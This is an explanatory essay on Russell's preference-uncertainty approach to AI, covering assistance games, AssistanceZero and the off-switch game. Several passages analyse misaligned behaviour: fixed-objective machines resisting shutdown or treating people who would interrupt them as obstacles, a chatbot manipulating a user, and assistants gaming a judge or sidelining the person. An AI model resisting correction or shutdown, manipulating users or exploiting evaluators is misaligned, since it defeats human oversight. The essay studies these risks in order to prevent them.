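# Machines that pursue human objectives under uncertainty, and the evidence from which they infer human preferences

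## Why a machine that serves people must be uncertain about their aims

In nearly all artificial intelligence designs, people supply an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model and thinks the field should give it up. He proposes instead machines whose only objective is to realise people's preferences. These machines do not know the preferences in advance and have to learn them from what people do. Whether they could work depends a good deal on how much a machine can learn about people's preferences from their behaviour.

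### The standard model

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the standard model to an older account of human reason. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty. He proposed weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest expected value. The founders of AI research applied this account to machines in the 1940s and 1950s, and considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. A route planner, for example, receives a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, and finds the route with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximize its rewards. Control theorists, statisticians and economists use the same approach under other names.

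A fixed objective suits chess and Go, where the rules define winning and nothing outside the game matters. Elsewhere, the stated objective nearly always leaves something out. An omitted item has no weight, so a machine that optimises the objective will give up any amount of that item for the smallest gain in something the objective includes. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a domestic robot in charge of hungry children and an empty refrigerator. The robot is working as designed when it cooks the cat, because its objective includes the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

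When the book came out, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the ethicist David Leslie both objected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would have the common sense to avoid such blunders. But knowing what people care about is different from acting on it. A standard-model machine may well know that the family loves the cat. That knowledge helps it predict what the family will do but does not change its objective.

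An error in a weak machine's objective was tolerable because someone could switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again. A more capable machine does more before anyone notices, and if it plans well it will treat a person who is about to interrupt it as an obstacle. The same error therefore does more harm as machines improve. Russell also claims that people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly. This is a judgement about human abilities, and he offers no proof of it, but it is hard to think of a counterexample outside games and other closed tasks. For those tasks he keeps the standard model as an extreme special case of his own.

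### What "obliged" means

Russell argues that AI borrowed a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Applied to machines, which have no such entitlement, the definition gives them objectives of their own and so gets their relation to people wrong. He would have machines pursue human objectives instead. Because those objectives are in people and not in machines, the machines will be uncertain about them, Russell writes, "while being obliged to pursue them on our behalf".

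The essay does not define "obliged", but in context it seems to describe the machine's design rather than a moral or contractual duty. The machine ranks its possible actions only by how far each is likely to realise what people prefer. A person under a moral or legal duty can weigh it against her own advantage and break it, but a machine built this way has no advantage of its own to weigh. It therefore cannot be disloyal, though it can still do harm if it is mistaken about what people want or if its makers built it badly.

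Economists call the difficulty of getting an employee to act in the employer's interest a principal–agent problem. The employee has interests besides the work, such as money and free time, so employers use wages, bonuses and supervision to bring the two sides into line. Russell's machine has no interests of its own, which removes the problem of incentives but not the problem of information. Even an employee who wanted only to help would still have to find out what the employer wanted.

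Russell's design does not give the machine a separate goal even for self-preservation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he compares his proposal with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and calls the third law, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, unnecessary. A machine that is useful to people already has a reason to keep itself working, but only to the extent that it is useful. Russell adds that any additional goal of surviving would make the machine's objective diverge from human well-being.

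Present-day language models may not meet this description. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell argued that they fail in a second way, different from pursuing a badly stated objective. Developers train them to imitate human behaviour, which is full of goals, and a good imitator is likely to acquire those goals and pursue them for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, which is a normal aim for a person but not for a machine. The kind of machine he wants would learn that someone wants coffee and fetch it, without coming to want coffee itself. If he is right about imitation, engineers have yet to build a machine without rival interests, and the comparison with the employee is too generous to current systems.

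### The three principles

*Human Compatible* condenses the proposal into three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever the machine learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell offers these principles to researchers and developers as a guide to design, not as laws for a machine to obey. The second principle does the most to prevent the failures described above. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to heed a person shouting "stop", because the shout can't change what it takes its objective to be. If the machine is uncertain, it can treat the shout as evidence about what it should be doing, and under some conditions it will also let people switch it off.

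The third principle ties the word "preference" to something observable. In Russell's view, a preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. The principle also makes the machine useful, since a machine that knew nothing of what people wanted could do little for them. The machine can learn from people's behavior without copying it. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's university education. A machine that watched him would conclude that he badly wants his children to be educated, and would look for a way to help that harmed nobody else.

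### A patient and two treatments

In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine may be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they continued to treat its objective as known. The philosopher Toby Ord told Russell that moral philosophy, too, hardly discussed uncertainty about what is valuable until recently. Russell gives medical advice as a case where the objective is not fully known, because nobody can list at the start what the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer each want. A version with one patient and invented numbers is enough to show when this uncertainty matters, and it makes the basic terms easier to grasp.

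A preference is a person's ranking of possible futures. In Russell's explanation, a person watches two films, each showing in full a life she might lead, and says which life she would rather have, or that she does not mind. Because no medical treatment has a certain result, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of five more years of life against a certainty of two. A reward function turns the ranking into numbers, one for each outcome or course of action. Suppose a patient has one of two reward functions, and let θ, the reward parameter, be the unknown quantity that identifies which one. If she values long life above all, treatment A is worth 10 to her and treatment B is worth 0. If she values comfort, the numbers are reversed.

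The machine's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to each value of θ before it has any evidence about this patient. Here the prior is 0.6 for long life and 0.4 for comfort. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. "Give A" is a policy, and so is "ask her, then give A if she says long life and B if she says comfort".

Suppose first that the machine cannot learn anything more. Treatment A has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the machine gives A. A standard-model machine with a fixed objective that scored A at 6 and B at 4 would do the same. In general, uncertainty about θ has no effect on behaviour if no evidence about θ can ever arrive. The machine would make the same decisions if it were given the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions as a known objective.

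Now suppose the machine can ask the patient, who answers truthfully, and that asking subtracts 1 for the delay and her trouble. Whichever answer she gives, she gets the treatment that is worth 10 to her, so asking yields 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 6 for choosing without asking. For the machine with the averaged objective, the scores for A and B stay at 6 and 4 whatever the patient replies. Asking would only lower its total from 6 to 5, so it never asks. This is why Russell calls the averaging step invalid once further evidence can arrive, and why he says the main difference between the two models is the flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running.

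The gap between 6 and 10 is an instance of a general inequality, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves for decisions that unfold over many steps. Write V(π, θ) for the value of policy π to a person whose reward parameter is θ. Then

max over π of E[V(π, θ)] ≤ E[max over π of V(π, θ)],

where E is the average over the machine's probabilities for θ. On the left, one policy has to serve every possible person at once. On the right, the machine learns θ first and fits the policy to it. The tailored policies can never do worse on average, so free and accurate information about the reward function never has negative value. When information has a price, the machine should pay up to the difference between the two sides, which for this patient is 4.

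If the prior for long life rises to 0.95, choosing without asking yields 9.5 while asking still yields 9, so the machine goes ahead without asking. It therefore asks when it is unsure and stops asking when it is nearly sure, without a separate rule about when to consult.

Now suppose the prior is still 0.6, but the patient, frightened and tired, reports her real priority only 80 per cent of the time. If she says "comfort", the machine uses Bayes' rule to calculate its posterior, the probability after the evidence, that she wants comfort. This is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73, so it gives B. With this policy she gets the right treatment 80 per cent of the time, which yields 8 − 1 = 7. Asking is better than choosing without asking only if her answers are right more than 70 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, hearing "comfort" brings the machine only to even odds, so the question is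 worth nothing even with no deduction for asking. How much a machine should defer to what people say and do therefore depends on how reliably their words and actions reflect their preferences.

Designers now build this sort of calculation into assistants. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant compares the expected reward of acting at once with the expected reward of asking first, minus a penalty for the question. The comparison also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong attempt, so the assistant can also learn by acting. This works well for booking a restaurant but poorly for surgery, where a mistake can be hard to reverse.

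### Whether there is one reward function to find

The example assumed that the patient has one of two reward functions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises this kind of assumption. It accepts that machines that defer to correction are a real improvement on machines with a fixed target, but points out that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. It also objects to inferring what machines ought to do from what people do, which it considers a value judgement presented as a modelling choice.

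The first point matters even in the small example. Suppose the patient wants neither treatment and would rather go home. The machine asks "long life or comfort?", she says "comfort", and it gives her B with growing confidence. Because the machine gave her real preference a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise, no further evidence would correct the mistake. Russell's remedy is a prior that gives some probability, possibly tiny, to every logically possible preference. That would cover the patient who wants to go home, but it does less for one who has no settled ranking and, after watching both films, can neither choose between them nor call them equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from the same three principles and argues that a safe design has to allow for incomplete preferences. Russell concedes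 that a "preference" is an idealisation, and that people are not born with the ones they hold as adults. He uses the idealisation anyway to get the theory started, which seems fair for a first model as long as readers keep it in mind when interpreting the results.

### From choices to eight kinds of evidence

The wording of the principles has changed over the past decade, but their substance has not. Russell's June 2016 article in Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, used the term human "values". He changed this to "preferences" in the 2019 book because readers took "values" to mean a moral code that he wanted to install. In the 2024 talk he said "interests", but later returned to "preferences" without distinguishing the two. The distinction could matter, since a smoker may prefer a cigarette that is against her interests.

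In October 2026, after OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, that he regretted introducing the term "value alignment". According to InternetUA's report on the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he objected that people take the term to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. His objection restates the second principle more bluntly.

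The account of the evidence has widened more. In 2016 the machine was to learn by observing human choices, and in 2019 from human behaviour. The 2022 essay takes behaviour "broadly construed" and lists "choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts, and social structures". It does not define these items, but the patient's life offers an example of each. Last year she chose the milder of two drugs. She has not cancelled a surgical appointment. She tells a nurse to stop the drip, asks to be home by Christmas, and explains to her doctor how she weighs nausea against extra months. She has signed a consent form for one procedure and no other. She still tends her garden at home, and her country has a law on what doctors may do for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Each of these could change the machine's probabilities for θ, but by different amounts. She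 may simply have forgotten the appointment, and the law reflects what legislators decided long before she fell ill.

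## The assistance game: how a person and a machine share one unknown goal

In the example of the two treatments, the patient only answered questions, while the machine did all the planning and treated her answers as data. But a patient who knows that a machine is learning from her can choose what she says and does based on what she expects the machine to infer. A model of this needs two decision-makers. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both act and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

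### The parts of the game

Alan Fern and colleagues studied an early version, a "hidden-goal" problem in which a helper watches someone work towards a goal that the helper cannot observe. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then defined a more general game, with Russell as one of the co-authors. The title (CIRL for short) refers to inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, the older technique of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. "Assistance game" is the broader and now more common name. The game has six parts:

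- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in (for the patient, her condition and the treatments she has had);
- two sets of actions, A^H for the person and A^R for the machine;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, with a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that the two players share;
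- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less (with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1).

Play starts with a random draw from the prior, which fixes the starting state and θ. The person observes θ and the machine does not. At each step both observe the state, both act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The best pair of policies, one per player, is the pair with the highest expected value of

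Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ).

Teaching and learning increase this sum only because a machine that knows more about θ earns more reward, which both players share. Fern's model includes only the learning. It treats the person as part of the machine's environment, with fixed behavior, so she never has a reason to teach.

The definition assumes that θ stays the same and that the person knows it from the start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, defended this only as a useful simplification in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. But someone who has never tasted tea or coffee can't reveal a preference between them by picking one. Hadfield-Menell was more worried about the set Θ. A social network's software measures how much people use the site, but not how much they regret using it. If Θ leaves out regret, no evidence could reveal it, as with the patient's wish to go home.

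### Planning over the machine's beliefs

Games in which several players share a reward but see different things are among the hardest planning problems. Known methods can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, because each player has to reason about everything the others might have seen. In an assistance game, only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single planner.

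A hypothetical coordinator sees everything the two players both see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The person applies the rule to her own θ and acts. The coordinator sees the action, works out which values of θ would have produced it, and updates the probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. It has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's current probabilities for θ, not on the rest of the history.

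The problem is still hard because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. If the person has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at every step. The plan also has to cover every set of probabilities the machine might assign to the values of θ, and these sets form a continuum. The coordinator is also fictional, so the solution describes what a person and a machine could achieve if they had agreed on a joint plan before she learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan.

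### Why the person should sometimes teach

In ordinary IRL, the machine assumes it is watching an expert who acts as if alone. One of the paper's examples shows why a sensible person would act differently. A person and a machine make paperclips and staples, with a reward of θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The machine initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Then the machine makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

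Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If the person acts as if alone, she makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. A machine that assumes she acts this way infers that θ is below 0.5. Its best response is to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the machine expects a lone expert to do that only when θ is exactly 0.5, so it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

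The same comparison gives the range of θ in which the person should teach, once the machine expects it. Making only staples yields 92(1 − θ) in total, and making a mix yields 1 + 50 = 51. The mix is better than only staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry better than only paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each throughout that range, while an expert acting alone would do so only at θ = 0.5. Her behaviour is pedagogic because she accepts a slightly worse result now for the sake of what the machine will learn.

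Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea at a larger scale in a simulated navigation task. On a grid, some areas were worth more than others, according to either three or ten features of the landscape. In the first half of each run a simulated person steered a robot while the learning program watched. In the second half the program started from a random square and steered by itself. One simulated person was an expert who simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose a path τ to maximise

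φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) counts the features along the path, φ_θ is the count that the learner would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets the weight of teaching against reward. In the example that the paper illustrates, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the learner found out where the peak was and little else. The teacher visited both good areas.

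Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the teaching paths did better on all three measures, including the most important one, the reward the learner lost by not knowing θ. The differences were far too large to be due to chance. However, no people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the learner was running. The experiment therefore shows that teaching would help if people did it well, but not that people do teach well.

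A follow-up varied how closely the learner expected the person to follow the best path. Teaching worked best when the learner expected the person to be good but fallible. A learner that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path. If it expects perfection, many reward functions share the same best path, and the person cannot show it which one is correct.

A person could take teaching further by using her actions as a code. In a maze where her moves carry no penalty, she could spell out her whole reward function in lefts and rights, like binary digits. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that such codes can carry any amount of information but are brittle. If the person and the machine differ even slightly about the code, there is no limit to how badly the machine may do, and it might even minimise what the person wants. A plain demonstration conveys less information but relies only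 on the assumption that people do roughly what they want.

### The block-building example

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which ordinary actions carry a clear message without any arbitrary code. The case also shows how badly things can go when a machine ignores the possibility that the person is teaching it. A person and a machine are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the machine places the last.

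Take first a literal machine, which assumes that the person acts as if alone. Let b be its prior probability for the wide shape. Someone building the wide shape alone always puts the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone has two equally good moves, and so puts it at the side half the time. If the machine sees a block go to the side, its posterior for the wide shape is therefore

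b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. With b = 0.2, the posterior is 0.33, so the machine puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts her own block on top instead, the machine becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block to finish it, so she gets the tall shape either way. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

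A pragmatic machine interprets the person's move as one she may have chosen for its effect on a learner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in stages. They start with the literal machine and let it make occasional errors. Next they ask what a person who knew she was dealing with that machine would do. Each correct block is worth +1 and each incorrect block −1. With b = 0.2 and a moderate error rate, the literal machine wrongly follows a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. After a side block it is less sure, and adds a second side block 34 per cent of the time. The person's expected rewards are then:

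| The person wants | She places at the side | She places on top |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, since that leaves the machine in no doubt about the goal. Someone who wants the wide shape still starts at the side. In the final step, the machine takes this into account and infers from a side block that the person wants the wide shape. Its posterior for that shape approaches 1 as her choices become more reliable, whatever the prior, so the ceiling of 2b/(1 + b) no longer applies. The person and the machine don't need to agree on a code beforehand, because both can work out the convention from what a person would do alone.

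The literal machine's errors in the middle step matter because, if it never erred and b were below 1/3, it would complete the tall shape after either move. The two columns of the table would then be equal, and neither move could become a signal. The person's reliability also matters, and the model represents it with β, which sets how strongly she favours the better move. At β = 5 and b = 0.2, a side block raises the pragmatic machine's probability for the wide shape to about 0.71, which is enough for the right decision but well short of certainty.

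Now suppose the person isn't teaching but acts as if alone, and wants the tall shape in 80 per cent of cases. The literal machine fails whenever she wants the wide shape, which is 20 per cent of the time. The pragmatic machine always builds the wide shape when she wants it, but it fails whenever she wants the tall shape and starts at the side, which is 40 per cent of the time. The literal machine therefore fails less often. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic machine gives the person more control even if its model of her is wrong, since each of her moves leads to a different result. She can learn that starting on top gets her the tall shape, whereas the literal machine builds the same shape wherever she starts. This is a good argument for a machine that someone uses every day and a weaker one for a machine she uses once.

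The proof covers a class of games called action-separable. In these games every goal has at least one best teaching move that it shares with no other goal, and a person who makes that move does as well as she would with a partner who knew the goal from the start. A program can then find the optimal pair of policies quickly, in time proportional to the product of the number of goals and the number of moves open to each player. The office-supplies game is outside the class because teaching slightly reduces the reward and three moves cannot distinguish a continuum of values. A game can belong to the class only if the person has at least as many moves as there are possible goals. In most realistic tasks she has far fewer, and the machine has to infer the goal from many actions.

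### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰, set in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. The person and the machine build a house together, but only the person has the plan. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and place or break blocks of various types, which gives each of them more than 20,000 possible actions. Each block that brings the structure closer to the plan adds 1 to the score, and each mistake subtracts 1. The machine can help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to decorate the finished house.

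Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of how the person behaves and looked for the machine's best response to it, rather than an optimal policy for both players. Finding that response is again a POMDP. They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when they have led to higher reward. The simulated person needed 200 placing and breaking actions when working alone and 203 with the PPO assistant, which contributed nothing to the house. After much tuning, the person needed 191 actions with the best version of the assistant, which built 7 per cent of the house.

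According to Laidlaw and colleagues, PPO had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guess at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The reward depended on the person's actions as well as the machine's, and even a sensible guess was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. One attempted remedy was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but the researchers note that it abandons the shared reward and could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

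The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. In an assistance game, the machine is not given the reward or the person's next action, so the network has to predict both. From the history of play, it produces four outputs: promising actions for the machine, an estimate of the total reward to come, probabilities for the person's next action, and probabilities for the type of block that belongs in each cell, which serve as its estimate of θ, the shared goal.

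To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations. In each one, it picks an action, samples a response from its predictions about the person, and works out the resulting position. It scores the step by the average reward, weighted by its current probabilities for θ. It repeats this until it reaches a position it has not examined before, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward, and then it uses the result to update its value estimates for the earlier positions. During training it usually plays the action that the search visited most. The network then learns to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards that followed, the person's actions, and the true plan, which is recorded for the training houses.

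The probabilities for θ change along each simulated continuation because the network makes new predictions after every action by the person. The search can therefore account for the benefit of waiting for her to reveal more of the plan.

With the same simulated person as before, human actions fell from 200 to 158 and the share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 per cent. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house itself. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the network's suggested actions, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computing time during play. A version without memory, whose network could not carry information from one step to the next, contributed nothing.

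An assistant that suits a simulated person may not suit a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half with an experienced player helping, and used the recordings to compare eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward predicted people poorly and built much faster than people did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. After ten minutes, the best of them had finished about 40 per cent of a house, while the people had finished 80 per cent. A hybrid that searched for rewarding actions but stayed close to the imitation model reached 75 per cent and predicted people nearly as well as the imitation models did. Assistants trained with such hybrids also worked best with the other models.

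The team compared three ways of making an assistant, using the hybrid as the simulated person. The first trained a model to predict a builder's next action, much as coding assistants complete a programmer's line. The second trained that model further to imitate the expert helper, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in chatbot training. The third was AssistanceZero.

| Assistant | Person's actions | House finished | Built by assistant |
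|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each practised on one house and then built it four more times, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with the human expert. The order varied, and participants did not know which helper was which. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

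This is the best evidence so far that a machine can plan sensibly while unsure about a very large number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about preferences in general, because the participants had the plan in front of them and so knew θ exactly, and every house came from a collection much like the one the assistant had trained on. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot learns to produce the answers that human raters prefer, because the team saw no good way to rate single building moves.

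### How well a pair can learn together

AssistanceZero came with no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what a fast algorithm can guarantee in a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round the person sees a new θ and acts, the machine sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The θs can come in any sequence that does not depend on how the two have played.

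The measure of success is assistance regret, the amount by which the two players' total reward over T rounds falls short of a target. The target is α times the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least a fraction α of the best fixed pair's reward.

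The best pair of policies is hard to find because there are so many pairs. With ten possible θs and ten actions for each player, there are already 10²⁰. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get around this by treating the machine's policy as a menu. The policy lists one response to each action the person might take, and she picks the combination of action and response that best suits her current θ. Adding an item to the menu never hurts her, but the longer the menu is, the less a new item helps. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and fast methods for problems that have it guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best result.

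The paper gives one algorithm for the person and one for the machine that together reach this fraction, with regret growing roughly as T^(3/4). If the two agree beforehand on a code for her to announce a change of policy, the regret grows only as √T. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is then 0.01 instead of 0.1. The paper also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that a computer with access to random numbers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which hardly any computer scientist believes.

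The limit applies to the hardest games of this kind. In the block-building game, for example, the pair can earn the maximum reward. The positive result depends on two strong assumptions. First, the machine sees the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant seldom finds out how much its help was worth. Second, the person must also follow an algorithm, which keeps her policy stable for long stretches so that the machine can adapt.

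### From the right objective to a trained model

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. They help researchers describe what a safe interaction with an advanced system would look like, but, he said, "it doesn't directly give us a recipe for how to implement those targets". He did not expect that just designing a system as the solution to an assistance game would do much to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the methods available at the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough.

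Deep learning makes the gap wider. AssistanceZero was designed with a separate network output for θ and a search that uses it. A large language model has no such part. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's responses score well in training, and many different internal procedures could produce those responses. One procedure might keep track of what the person could want and ask a question when the answer matters. Another might ask because questions of that type scored well. They look the same in training but may behave differently in a new situation. The theory of assistance games identifies which procedure developers should want but gives them no way to ensure they get it. The objection is sound, though a developer who wanted to instil a fixed objective would face the same problem.

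*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book, is sceptical even of a machine with explicit uncertainty, because so many components have to be right at once. For example, the machine has to learn a particular person's preferences, so its designers must somehow identify that person within a model of the world that the machine has yet to learn. If they get this wrong, the machine will serve the "preferences" of something else. The review leans towards machines that predict how highly a person would rate each action after long thought and take the one with the highest predicted rating, arguing that errors in the prediction would do less harm. Readers replied that "after long thought" also needs a definition.

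Another approach is to help without inferring the person's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only text that a language model can predict with high confidence and leaves the rest to the programmer. This saves her from writing the routine parts and lets her make the design decisions, but the assistant can offer little when the help she needs is not predictable.

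Laidlaw and colleagues would rather train language models in assistance games directly. The actions are chat messages, and θ is a written task description that the assistant can't see. One language model plays the user, and another reads the description and judges at the end whether the assistant has completed the task. Since the score depends on the whole conversation, the assistant has a reason to ask questions. It also has less reason to deceive the user, because that would not fool the judge. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user too, so the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed. These incentives depend on the judge, and an assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

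*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same setup, although it describes the problem as one about the value of information. The experiment took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to fifteen details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. When it could ask nothing, the share was about 14 per cent with or without training, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better. In a study with 76 people, the trained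 model's images matched the target more closely, after fewer questions and in less time.

The trained model was much worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it chose the number itself, it asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details than when the experimenters set the number. An assistant that fully solved the game would keep asking as long as the answers were worth having. But in training this model had never decided when to stop, and there was no penalty for asking questions. It seems to have learned the skill it practised rather than the general principle, as one would expect from the objection about trained models.

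*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* does not rely on training for this. Its assistant keeps an explicit, weighted list of things the user might mean, and a separate procedure uses the list to decide whether to ask or act. In simulated household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. This assistant is uncertain by design, but a language model still writes the list and sets the weights, and it may leave out what the user wants.

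## When uncertainty makes a machine accept correction, and when it does not

People need to be able to stop a machine that is about to do harm. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent them from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that uncertainty about the objective removes that reason if the person at the switch knows what she wants and never errs. Later work mostly concerns people who err or know less than the machine, and machines that start from wrong assumptions.

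### The off-switch game

The machine is considering an action, such as booking a hotel, and does not know U, the action's value to the person. It moves first, with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait. The person, who knows U, then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0. Both receive the same payoff, as in every assistance game.

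A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Without waiting, the machine has to choose between acting and switching off on the strength of its average estimate. By the same inequality that gave the value of asking the patient about her two treatments,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The difference between the two sides, Δ, measures the machine's incentive to leave the switch alone:

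Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first quantity is what the machine would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. If the machine thinks the action could be good and could be bad, both quantities are above zero and it strictly prefers to wait.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the action in all the bad cases. The difference, Δ, is 6.

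The argument works only if the person's choice is connected to U. Suppose lightning, instead of a person, knocks out the machine 30 per cent of the time. Lightning stops good and bad actions equally often, so leaving itself exposed would yield the machine 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than the 1 it would get by acting at once. The machine therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the person.

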